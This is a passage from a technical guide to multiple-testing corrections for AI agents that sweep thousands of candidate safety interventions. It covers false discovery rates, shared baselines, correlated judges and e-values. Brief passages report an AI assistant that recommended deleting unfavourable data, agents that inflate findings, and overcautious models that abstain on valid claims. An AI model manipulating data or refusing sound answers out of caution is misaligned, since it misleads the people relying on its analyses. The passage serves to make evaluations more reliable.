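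BH's cutoff loosens as the list of discoveries grows, which also creates a weakness in automated sweeps. If agents add 100 minor variants of a fix already known to work, and all 100 pass easily, BH at 5% loosens its cutoff from 0.0013 to about 0.0041. False discoveries among the other 2,000 candidates then rise from 2.5 to nearly 8, or 11% of the new findings. The FDR of the full list is still below 5%, but readers who care only about new interventions get more than twice the error rate they expect. Agents that build on their own successes produce such variants without intending to deceive. One remedy is to decide which interventions count as new before anyone sees the scores, then run BH on those alone.

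### Weighting candidates by prior plausibility

Bonferroni and BH treat a carefully reasoned proposal and a random change to a prompt alike. Weighting lets the team treat them differently. Before the sweep, the team gives each candidate a non-negative weight w, with the weights averaging 1, and then replaces each p-value p with p/w. A weight of 5 makes a candidate's cutoff five times as high, and a weight below 1 lowers it.

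Weighted Bonferroni is valid by the union bound. A null with weight w passes with probability at most wα/m, and the weights sum to m, so these probabilities sum to at most α. Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, stress that any non-negative weights work, provided their sum does not exceed m. For BH, the usual guarantee also requires the weights to be independent of the p-values, as *A Unified Multiple Testing Framework based on rho-values* (2023) sets out. A team may base weights on published work, results from another benchmark or reviewers' forecasts, but not on the scores it is about to test.

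Suppose reviewers choose the 100 proposals they find most promising in the running example and give each a weight of 5. The other 1,900 then each receive a weight of 0.79. If the reviewers have some skill, 30 of their choices might work, compared with about 5 if they have none.

| Real improvements found | No weights | Skilled reviewers | Reviewers with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 15 | 17 | 14 |
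| BH, 5% | 50 | 55 | 47 |

The gain from good choices is about twice the loss from useless ones. Roeder and Wasserman find the same imbalance more generally when a few candidates get large weights and the rest keep weights close to 1. Extreme weights are riskier. Testing only a shortlist amounts to giving everything else a weight of zero, as *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization* (2016) points out. If the team tested only the skilled reviewers' 100 choices, BH would find about 23 of the 30 that work, but the team would miss all 70 real improvements outside the shortlist. This can still be the right decision if training a candidate is expensive, but moderate weights are better if the agents have already trained and scored all 2,000.

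### Tests that nobody counted

All these procedures need the true value of m. Suppose the agents test 2,000 candidates, 1,900 of them null, but log only the 200 with the best scores. An analyst who applies Bonferroni at 5% to the log will use a cutoff of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. Every null that passes this cutoff will be in the log, because the agents discarded only the poor results. On average, 0.48 nulls will pass, and the probability of at least one false discovery is 38%.

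BH does worse. Its limits are now ten times as loose, and at a nominal 5% it returns about 171 discoveries, of which 81 (47.5%) are false. With the full count, the false share would be 4.75%. Without any correction it was 51%, so leaving out the failures undoes almost the entire correction, though the result is still labelled "FDR 5%".

When the missing tests are known failures, the analyst can set m to 2,000 and give each missing candidate a p-value of 1. None of these candidates would have passed, so the discoveries are the same as with a complete log. The analyst can also assign a p-value of 1 to a candidate that an agent abandons halfway through scoring. This can only understate the evidence for that candidate, so the guarantee still holds.

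Multiple attempts at the same candidate are harder to handle. If an agent scores each candidate on five metrics and reports only the best p-value, a null has up to five chances to pass. If the metrics are independent, the probability of at least one false discovery under Bonferroni would rise from about 5% to 21%. The analyst should then count 10,000 tests, or equivalently multiply each reported p-value by five. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices of this kind, including metrics, unreported pilot studies, changes of model version after a first look at the results, random seeds chosen for their answers, and runs excluded after the fact.

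Agents make such searches easy and may even suggest them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant that helps staff analyse online experiments. In some sessions it recommended techniques such as deleting the readings from unfavourable days. Analysts' limited time used to restrict how many comparisons anyone tried, but it no longer does. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after the results were known, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the data.

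Asking the agent to correct for its own search does not solve the problem. The agents in *Inference after coding agents* sometimes applied multiple-testing corrections, but their error rates stayed too high. An agent decides which analyses belong in the batch after it has seen the data, so the number of tests it corrects for, m, depends on the search.

The researchers propose measuring the search instead of counting it. They rerun the agent from the same starting point on many random subsamples of the data. They then compare how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks at least as good as it did originally (a₁) with how often it does so otherwise (a₀). The corrected p-value is

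p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

In one test, an agent studied whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes. It examined six outcomes, chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate" and reported p = 0.0123. It picked that analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable reruns and 32 of 500 others, which raises the p-value to 0.030. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would have given 0.074, because it allows for the worst case, in which the tests overlap as little as possible and the agent always reports the smallest p-value.

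On simulated data without any real effects, this method cut the share of analyses with false discoveries from 98% to 5%. It also reduced power, so that the corrected test detected a real effect 49% of the time when a test specified in advance would have detected it 79% of the time. The method is poorly suited to a large sweep, because the immigration example needed 1,000 reruns to correct a single p-value. That would be prohibitively expensive if each rerun involved training a model.

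In a sweep, it is usually easier to keep a reliable count of tests from the beginning. Agents cannot learn a candidate's score without calling the scoring program, so that program can record every call, including those for candidates the agents later drop. The agents must not be able to edit this log or use the prompts to score candidates outside the program.

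## Choosing which error rate to control when adopting a safety intervention

Once a team has a reliable count of its tests, it has to decide which kind of error to limit. The right choice depends on what the team will do with the list of discoveries and how much harm a false discovery would cause.

### What each error rate promises

The table compares six guarantees on the 2,000-candidate sweep.

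| Error rate | Guarantee | Real improvements found | Expected false discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-test error, 5% | Each null has at most a 5% chance of passing | 91 | 95 |
| FWER, 5% | At most 5% of sweeps produce any false discovery | 15 | 0.05 |
| k-FWER, 5%, with k = 3 | At most 5% of sweeps produce three or more false discoveries | 21 | 0.14 |
| Expected number, limit of 1 | Sweeps produce at most one false discovery on average | 39 | 0.95 |
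| False discovery exceedance, 5% | At most 5% of sweeps produce a list that is more than 10% false | 46 | 1.9 |
| FDR, 5% | The false share averages at most 5% across sweeps | 50 | 2.5 |

The per-test error rate is appropriate for a single planned comparison, according to *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021). Controlling it does not limit the share of false discoveries in a list of interventions that pass their tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), which describes an AI agent that tests hypotheses, points out that every discovery is false if every hypothesis is null.

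*Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* proposes the k-FWER, the probability of k or more false discoveries, for people who can tolerate a few. Using a p-value cutoff of kα/m for each of m tests keeps the expected number of false discoveries at or below kα, so the k-FWER can't exceed α.

False discovery exceedance control limits the probability that the share of false discoveries in a list is above a chosen value. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) gives a procedure for independent tests that starts with the smallest p-value and adds one candidate at a time. At each step, it calculates the 95th percentile of the number of nulls that could have passed the current cutoff, and it stops when that number exceeds 10% of the list. If the p-values in the running example fall where expected, it stops at 48 candidates, compared with about 52 for BH at 5%.

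None of these guarantees ensures that a discovery is large enough to matter. An intervention that lowers the unsafe rate by only 0.01 points counts as a true discovery. A team that needs a gain of at least 1 point should make "the gain is 1 point or less" the null hypothesis, which raises the uncorrected cutoff from 1.6 to 2.6 points. A one-sided test does protect against claiming that a harmful intervention helps, because its null hypothesis includes interventions that do harm. If all 1,900 nulls raised the unsafe rate by half a point, about 30 would pass an uncorrected 5% test, but fewer than one would pass BH at 5%.

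### Matching the guarantee to the decision

The FDR is the best error rate to control when choosing a shortlist of interventions for further study, because a false discovery wastes a follow-up experiment, while a missed improvement may never be tested again. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, give the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where researchers want as many leads as possible but too many false ones would burden the confirmatory phase. Pan (2013), in *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies*, likewise describes the FDR as the preferred criterion for genomic screening.

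When a team deploys several interventions together and a useless one only adds running cost, the harm depends on how many useless ones it deploys. The FWER doesn't measure this, because it doesn't distinguish a list with ten errors from a list with one. *Why are two mistakes not worse than one* (2016) proposes controlling the expected number of false claims in clinical studies, where the FWER is standard. But if each intervention guards against a different danger, a single false discovery leaves one danger unguarded, and the FWER is the better choice. The team should also test the full set as one candidate, since interventions that work separately may interfere with each other.

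Suppose a developer releases a model because it believes one particular intervention made the model safe enough. If that intervention does nothing, the other 51 discoveries on the list don't make the release any safer. Benjamini and Hochberg themselves say that FWER control matters when researchers choose one treatment from several that beat the standard.

Controlling the FWER therefore makes the most sense when a single false assurance is enough to cause the harm. But a strict cutoff also rules out most interventions that work, leaving users exposed to the harms those interventions would have prevented.

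### Putting a price on each mistake

A small cost model makes this trade-off explicit. Let r be the cost of adopting a null intervention divided by the cost of missing a real improvement. If a candidate has probability q of being null, adopting it costs q × r on average and rejecting it costs 1 − q. Adoption is the cheaper choice when

q < 1 / (1 + r)

If a false adoption is ten times as bad as a missed improvement, the team should adopt a candidate only if its chance of being null is below 9%.

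In the running example, a measured gain of z points is e^(3z − 4.5) times as likely to come from a real improvement as from a null. Before the test, the odds that a candidate works are 1 to 19. Combining these gives the cutoff that minimizes the expected cost:

z = 1.5 + ln(19r) / 3

The next table gives the expected cost of each strategy for the whole sweep, in units of one missed improvement.

| Strategy | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
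|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 104 | 959 | 9,500 |
| BH, 10% | 45 | 103 | 690 |
| BH, 5% | 53 | 75 | 300 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 85 | 86 | 90 |
| Adopt nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best cutoff | 43 (2.5 points) | 71 (3.2 points) | 90 (4.0 points) |

We define r as the harm of a false adoption divided by the harm of missing an effective intervention. In this sweep, BH at 10% is close to the best strategy when r = 1, but slightly worse than adopting nothing when r = 10. BH at 5% is the right cutoff if r is about 5, and Bonferroni is right if r is about 110. At r = 1,000, even Bonferroni would do worse than adopting nothing.

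A real team would have to guess the base rate and effect size used in this calculation. If only 1% of the candidates worked, each of the best cutoffs would rise by about 0.55 points. Adding up the harm from each error may also be wrong, since a second false safety claim may do less harm than the first, or much more. Sinha, Sinha and colleagues (2005), in *Local false discovery rate and minimum total error rate approaches*, explored a related criterion, minimum total error, in a search for interesting regions of the genome, and considered it a sensible alternative to controlling the classical error rates.

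### Where the false discovery rate can mislead

A team usually has only one sweep, and the false share of its list can be far higher than the average. In the running example, BH at 5% produces a list that is more than 10% false in roughly one sweep in 20. The false share varies more when there are fewer discoveries. With only 20 real improvements among the 2,000 candidates, a typical list has five or six entries, so one false discovery makes up about a sixth of it. The false share is at least that high in about a quarter of sweeps. Roquain points out that when all the tests are equally correlated, the false share need not settle near its average, no matter how many tests there are.

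Controlling the FDR also guarantees little about the top-scoring candidate. In a list of 52, that candidate could be null in every sweep and still contribute only 1.9% to the false share. In the running example, it is null only about once in 5,000 sweeps, but that is because the sweep includes 100 strong improvements that could outscore a null. A team may also prefer a candidate lower on the list because it is cheaper to run, and one that barely clears BH's 5% cutoff has about a 17% chance of being null. An FWER guarantee covers every candidate on the list at once, so it applies whichever one the team picks.

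*Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) presents a more flexible method. It calculates an upper bound on the share of false discoveries in every possible subset of candidates, and all the bounds hold simultaneously at a chosen confidence level. A team can therefore inspect the results, choose any subset and look up its bound.

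Easy discoveries also loosen BH's cutoff, as the 100 minor variants did in the earlier example, and the effect is worst when none of the new interventions works. *Multiple hypotheses testing and expected number of type I. errors* (Finner and Roters, 2002) gives formulas for the number of false rejections when every hypothesis is null. In a large batch of independent nulls, BH at 5% makes only about 0.055 false discoveries on average. If none of the 2,000 new interventions works but the agents add some known fixes that are certain to pass, the looser cutoff raises that average.

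| Known fixes added | Expected false discoveries | Chance of at least one | FDR of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 65% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 17 | nearly 100% | 4.2% |

With 100 known fixes added to the tests, the team would almost certainly announce some new interventions, and all of them would be false. The false discovery rate guarantee would still hold, because only about 5 of the 105 discoveries would be false, which is less than 5%. Under Bonferroni, adding the fixes would only make the cutoff stricter.

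Easy discoveries can have this effect without anyone adding them on purpose. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two heart-attack treatments in 421 patients. One family of 15 comparisons included deaths in hospital, which were lower with the new treatment (p = 0.0095). Bonferroni accepts only three comparisons, which concern allergic reactions and bleeding. BH at 5% also accepts mortality, because the fourth-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.013. If the trial had not measured the three easier outcomes, BH would have accepted none of the remaining 12, including mortality.

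### Adopting nothing

A procedure that never adopts any intervention has an FDR of zero, because an empty list counts as having no false discoveries. It also satisfies every other guarantee in the first table, so Roquain treats error control and power as inseparable.

AI systems that check scientific claims can behave in a similar way. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a benchmark that measures whether pipelines of several cooperating agents reduce the FDR of AI-generated claims. It covers biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. Across the five models tested, the pipelines left many more valid claims unrecognized, because models answered "Uncertain" instead of risking a mistake. In many conditions, this left the FDR undefined, because the benchmark, unlike Benjamini and Hochberg, does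 not set the FDR of an empty list to zero.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, whereas GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all claims as valid, so its FDR of 0.75 was close to the share of false claims it received. When models repeatedly refined their own answers, the FDR rose for every model tested. Two of the three named models are well behind the best current models, so newer ones may not err in the same direction.

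*TRUST Agents* (2026), which describes a system for checking news claims, shows how much measured accuracy can depend on how abstentions are scored. The original pipeline answered "uncertain" in about 70% of cases, and a more elaborate version did so in about 82%. The original pipeline's accuracy was about 19% when uncertain answers counted as wrong, 52% when they were all treated as "true", and 48.5% when they were all treated as "false".

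Abstaining can still be the right decision. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that an unsupported scientific conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion. But a low error rate is informative only alongside the share of real improvements found. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) compared fact-checking methods at the same 2% limit on the FDR in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*. Their method accepted 71.7% of the true claims (its recall), while simpler methods accepted 47.4%. A team running a safety sweep can estimate its own recall by planting some interventions already known to work and counting how many pass. It should leave them out of the BH list because they would loosen the cutoff.

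### Requiring a safety gain without a capability loss

A model that refuses everything gives no unsafe answers, so an adoption decision also needs a test of whether the model is still useful. The lack of a statistically significant drop on a capability benchmark is a common but inadequate reason to approve a candidate, because a small benchmark can miss a large loss. For example, if a benchmark has 200 questions and exactly one of the original and modified models is correct on 10% of them, a one-sided 5% test would miss a true loss of 2 percentage points 77% of the time. A team that used this rule could get more candidates approved by testing them on fewer questions.

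The solution is a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. The team first decides on the largest loss it would accept, say 2 points. The null hypothesis is that the candidate loses at least that much, and the candidate passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. With 1,000 questions and a standard error of 1 point, a candidate passes at the 5% level if its measured loss is below 2 − 1.645, or about 0.36 points.

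| Capability questions | Candidate that loses 2 points passes if no loss is detected | Candidate that loses 2 points passes non-inferiority | Harmless candidate passes non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 77% | 5% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 5% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 1% | 5% | 99% |

Under the non-inferiority test, a small benchmark leads the team to reject harmless candidates instead of approving damaging ones. This gives the team a reason to collect more data.

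The *intersection–union rule* allows a candidate to be adopted only if it passes both the safety test and the capability test, each at the 5% level. Pan lists this rule among the methods that clinical trials use to reach one overall conclusion. It needs no correction for running two tests. A candidate that should be rejected either fails to improve safety, which gives it at most a 5% chance of passing the safety test, or loses too much capability, which gives it at most a 5% chance of passing the capability test. Passing both tests can't be more likely than passing one, so the chance of wrongly adopting the candidate is at most 5%.

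The rule reduces power. If the two results are independent, a real improvement with no capability loss passes both 1,000-prompt tests 58% of the time (0.91 × 0.64). Each further requirement lowers this figure. A candidate with no capability loss would pass five independent capability tests of that size only 11% of the time.

In a sweep, the team can take the larger of each candidate's two p-values and apply Bonferroni or BH to those. This is valid, but it applies the stricter cutoff to capability too. With 1,000 capability questions, BH at 5% would find fewer than one of the 100 real improvements on average, even if none of them reduced capability. To pass, a candidate would have to beat the baseline on capability by at least a point. With 4,000 questions, BH would find about 38, compared with 50 when safety is the only requirement.

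## Tests that share benchmark items, baselines and judges

The calculations so far have mostly treated the 2,000 tests as independent. In a real sweep, though, the candidates answer the same prompts, the agents compare them with one baseline, many candidates are small variations on each other, and a single model usually judges all the answers. A chance error can therefore affect many tests at once.

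An uncorrected sweep still produces 95 false discoveries on average, but the number varies more from sweep to sweep. Suppose the 1,900 nulls are 19 interventions, each in 100 nearly identical versions whose scores rise and fall together. About 38% of sweeps would then have no false discoveries, and the rest would have 100, 200 or more.

### One baseline for every candidate

A shared baseline has a similar effect even when the candidates have nothing else in common. Suppose the agents measure the unsafe rates of the baseline and each candidate on separate random samples of prompts. Each score has a standard error of 0.71 points, so each difference between a candidate and the baseline has a standard error of 1 point, as in the running example. The candidates' errors are independent, but the baseline's error enters all 2,000 comparisons, so if the baseline looks less safe than it is, every candidate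 looks better by comparison.

| Error in the baseline's score | Nulls that pass an uncorrected 5% test | Discoveries under BH at 10% | False share of the BH list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error too safe | 1 | a handful | near 0% |
| None | 19 | 65 | 0.2% |
| 1 standard error too unsafe | 175 | 103 | 8% |
| 1.5 standard errors too unsafe | 388 | 148 | 33% |
| 2 standard errors too unsafe | 707 | 555 | 82% |

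The average over all possible baseline errors is still 95 nulls, although half of all sweeps would have fewer than 19. BH's guarantee also still holds, because the FDR is an average over the same baseline errors. But in about one sweep in 15, the baseline scores at least 1.5 standard errors less safe than it really is, and a third or more of the BH list is false.

### What pairing and repeated baseline runs remove

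Pairing removes some of the luck in the choice of prompts, because unusually hard prompts make both scores worse and leave the difference unchanged. The tests are still not independent, because every candidate is compared with the same baseline answers.

For two null candidates that each disagree with the baseline on 10% of prompts, the correlation between their measured gains is

correlation = (share of prompts on which both disagree with the baseline) / 10%

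The overlap depends on what causes the disagreements. If they arise only because models answer the same prompt differently between runs, the correlation is 0.5, and the table above also applies to the paired sweep. If answers are instead perfectly repeatable, and each null fixes a random quarter of the baseline's unsafe answers and makes an equal number of safe ones unsafe, the correlation is only about 0.16. Even then, a shared error of one standard deviation would lower the number of nulls that pass to 25 or raise it to 165.

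Running the baseline several times and averaging its answers removes the first kind of shared error. The next table assumes that all disagreement comes from random answers.

| Baseline runs | Nulls that pass, baseline 1 standard error too safe | Nulls that pass, baseline 1 standard error too unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 175 |
| 10 | 39 | 151 |
| 100 | 76 | 114 |

Running the baseline ten times instead of once adds less than 0.5% to the compute needed to score 2,000 candidates. It also reduces the standard error of each comparison from 1 point to 0.74 points, which raises the power of an uncorrected test from 91% to 99%.

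Repeated runs do not reduce data noise, which comes from the chance selection of prompts in the benchmark. They also do not reveal the effect of chance in training. When a team tests whether a new training method is safer than the old one, a baseline model that happened to come out unusually unsafe will look unsafe however many runs or prompts the team uses. To detect this, the team would have to train the baseline again with different random seeds.

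### One judge for every answer

One kind of judge error is a constant bias, such as marking an answer safe whenever it includes a warning. The bias cancels out in a comparison with the baseline if the intervention leaves the number of warnings unchanged, but it creates a false gain if the intervention adds warnings. This false gain is a case of proxy–target divergence, which no correction for multiple tests addresses.

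The other kind is random error that the candidates share. A judge may misread some prompts and misgrade many candidates' answers to them in the same way. A different sample of prompts would produce different mistakes, so they average out as the benchmark grows. A test that counts each prompt as one observation already includes this error in its standard error.

Teams often add judges to reduce such errors, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when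 their companies and architectures differed.

These shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on panels of judges. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, and the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n judges with an average correlation ρ is

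n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For this panel of ten, the formula gives the equivalent of about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is about five here. The formula describes how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is right.

On a general benchmark, stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each 91–93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-preference dataset, the correlation was 0.60, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Individually, they agreed with the reference labels 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote agreed 68% of the time. Adding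 weaker open models to form a mixed panel of 11 raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.1 and the majority vote's agreement to 71%.

Using a different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate with those of decision models, which are cheaper, faster alternatives for scoring answers against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

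Counting every vote as a separate observation is a statistical mistake. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad responses on panels of 100 prompts with ten judges each. On one category of prompts, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent was significant in 79% of panels, while one that treated each prompt as a single observation was significant in 52%. For mathematics, the difference was no more than 2%. In the running example, suppose three judges score every answer and their votes on each prompt have a correlation of 0.60. Counting 3,000 votes instead of 1,000 prompts would raise the number of nulls that pass an uncorrected 5% test from 95 to about 250.

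### When Benjamini–Hochberg survives dependence

The earlier proof that BH controls the FDR assumed that each null's p-value is independent of the other p-values. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) replaced this assumption with a weaker one, *positive regression dependence*. Roughly, a higher score for a null candidate must never make high scores for the other candidates less likely. Formally, consider any set of outcomes where raising the scores of an outcome in the set always gives another outcome in the set. The probability of that set, given a null's score, must never fall as the null's score increases. This condition must hold for every null, but it need not hold for the real improvements.

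BH controls the false discovery rate under this condition because an ineffective intervention that passes by chance tends to do so when many others pass too, so it makes up a small share of the discoveries. If ineffective interventions did well mainly when effective ones did badly, each false discovery would make up a larger share.

For one-sided tests with normally distributed scores, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate if no null is negatively correlated with any other candidate. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that comparing many treatments with one control meets this condition, so candidates that share a baseline meet it too. Paired safe-or-unsafe scoring also meets it almost automatically on a large benchmark. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two candidates that both disagree with the same baseline answer must disagree in the same direction. A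 candidate with exactly zero effect therefore can't be negatively correlated with any other.

The condition can fail in several situations that arise in sweeps:

- **A moving baseline.** Agents often compare each new candidate with the best one so far. If candidate A scores well by luck, it looks better against the original baseline, but its successor B looks worse against A. If all three scores have independent errors of the same size, the two comparisons have a correlation of −0.5.
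- **Averaged or graded scores.** If the baseline's score on a prompt is 0.4 rather than 0 or 1, one candidate can score above it and another below. An intervention that makes a model stricter about drugs and laxer about weapons could then be negatively correlated with one that does the opposite.
- **Two-sided tests.** These look for a change in either direction. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) explains that such a test combines two tails of the bell curve that push correlated scores in opposite directions, so positive correlations are no longer enough.

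The excess is modest in the worst examples researchers have constructed. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found examples with normally distributed scores in which BH at 10% has an FDR of about 15% for one-sided tests and 12% for two-sided tests. In the one-sided example, the nulls are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the real improvements. These figures are only lower bounds on the worst-case FDR, which may be higher. The ratio of the actual FDR to the target grows without limit as the target gets stricter.

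Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, reached a more reassuring result for a fixed number of tests. As the target approaches zero, any proportional excess of the false discovery rate over the target disappears unless at least one null is almost perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, with another candidate. This result doesn't rule out Lei's examples because the number of tests in them can grow. Lyu and Wang acknowledge that most of their results concern small numbers of tests, where BH is less popular, so the results offer limited reassurance about a sweep of 2,000.

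### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

A team that can't justify positive dependence can use a stricter version of BH, also from Benjamini and Yekutieli. It runs BH at level α divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

which is about 8.2 for 2,000 tests. To guarantee an FDR of 10%, the team therefore runs BH at 1.2%.

This sum comes from the worst possible relationship between a null's p-value and the length of the list. Divide the p-values up to α into m slices of width α/m. A null in the first slice can be a discovery on a list of one, where it makes up the whole list. A null in the second slice needs a list of at least two, where it makes up at most half, and so on. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore at most

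(α/m) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

Adding up the contributions of all the nulls and dividing α by the sum brings the total back to at most α.

In the running example, the correction reduces the number of real improvements found from 62 to 28. The required gain rises from 2.7 points to 3.6, and expected false discoveries fall from 6.5 to 0.3 if the tests are independent. Finding 80% of the real improvements would take about 1,900 prompts per candidate with the correction, compared with 1,300 for ordinary BH.

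That correction gives up a lot of statistical power to protect against an unlikely arrangement. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the joint distribution that reaches the same factor when all the hypotheses are null as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". Ordinary BH is usually the better choice for one-sided tests against a fixed baseline. The correction makes more sense when a sweep mixes different baselines or runs two-sided tests.

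### Resampling the prompts: the Westfall–Young method

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction allows for any correlation, whereas the Westfall–Young method estimates the correlation from the data. It controls the FWER and asks how large the best gain in the sweep would be if no candidate worked. One version for a prompt benchmark goes like this:

1. For every candidate, calculate its average gain over the baseline, divided by its standard error.
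2. Subtract each candidate's average gain from its score on every prompt. All candidates now have an average gain of zero, but prompts that were unusually good or bad for several candidates remain so.
3. Draw 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Use the same draw for every candidate.
4. Recalculate all 2,000 standardized gains and record the largest.
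5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The cutoff is the value that the largest gain exceeds in only 5% of the draws.

Using the same draw for every candidate is essential because it preserves the correlations from shared prompts, baseline answers and judge errors. A step-down version removes the candidates that pass and repeats the procedure on the rest, which improves on a single pass much as Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni.

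Correlation makes this cutoff less strict than Bonferroni's, because correlated nulls often pass together and the union bound counts those overlaps more than once. Two thousand correlated scores behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so the largest is usually less extreme. The table shows the cutoff in the running example if every pair of candidates had the same correlation.

| Correlation between candidates | Gain needed, FWER of 5% | Real improvements found |
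|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.05 points | 15 |
| 0.16 | 4.0 points | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 points | 25 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 points | 63 |

Bonferroni would require 4.06 points in every row. The method therefore improves on Bonferroni only a little when tests are weakly correlated, but a lot when they are near-duplicates. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a small example in which six groups of mice received different solutions and a seventh served as the shared control. Westfall and Young's resampling found three significant differences at an FWER of 5%, and BH found four at an FDR of 5%. Bonferroni would have found two, but Holm would also have found three.

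The cutoff depends on rare, extreme scores, and resampling may not reproduce those scores accurately if each candidate disagrees with the baseline on only 100 prompts. Resampling also cannot detect an error that is the same on every prompt, such as one caused by an unlucky training run of the baseline.

### E-values and the e-BH procedure

Another approach changes the measure of evidence instead of modelling the dependence. An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null, the reverse of p-values. An e-value can be thought of as the amount a tester has after staking $1 against the null at odds that are fair if the null is true. Ending up with $100 or more is strong evidence against the null, because this would happen at most 1% of the time if the null were true.

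The ratio e^(3z − 4.5) from the cost model, which compares a 3-point improvement with no effect, is an e-value because its average is 1 when the intervention has no effect. A tester who doesn't want to assume an effect size can convert a p-value p into an e-value with the formula κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of about 50.

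*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced the *e-BH* procedure. For m candidates and a target false discovery rate of α, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kα). The top k candidates are the discoveries. With 2,000 candidates and α set to 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 20,000, while a list of 20 discoveries needs each e-value to be at least 1,000.

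This rule controls the FDR under any dependence. If a null with e-value e is on a list of k discoveries, the rule requires e ≥ m/(kα), so the null's share of the list, 1/k, is at most αe/m. Since e averages at most 1, each null contributes at most α/m to the FDR, and all m₀ nulls together contribute at most αm₀/m. This proof requires no assumption about how the candidates' e-values are related. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the proof still works if some nulls' e-values average more than 1, as long as the nulls' averages add up to no more than m.

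The guarantee that e-BH provides reduces its power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR is often much lower than the target, which has limited its use. In the running example, e-BH at 10% finds about 22 real improvements with the e-value that correctly assumes a 3-point effect, and about 15 with the converted p-values. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction finds 28 under the same guarantee, so e-values offer no advantage here for a single batch with one measurement per candidate. They are more useful when evidence accumulates over time, because a tester can multiply e-values from successive batches of new data.

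### DISCO: false discoveries about model behaviour

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied e-BH to AI agents at Google DeepMind. The agents look for patterns in the behaviour of one fixed model, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes, or drawing mostly right-handed people in certain scenes. They don't test interventions, so a false discovery here is a claimed pattern that doesn't exist.

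The researchers first tested five methods that rely on a language model's judgement, without any statistical test. One asks the model about its own behaviour, and another uses an investigator agent that keeps a research log and uses it to choose its next questions. The five methods' FDRs, averaged over the tasks, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. Results also depended on which model served as the agent. When one method searched for recipe patterns, its FDR was 0.83 with a Gemini model and 0.08 with a Claude model.

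The researchers then used half of each method's question budget to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new answers, and applied e-BH at 10%. This brought the FDR close to the target overall but lost 36% of the true discoveries. The FDR stayed above the target on some image tasks, reaching 0.29 in one case, possibly because some of the proposed patterns were not clear enough to test properly.

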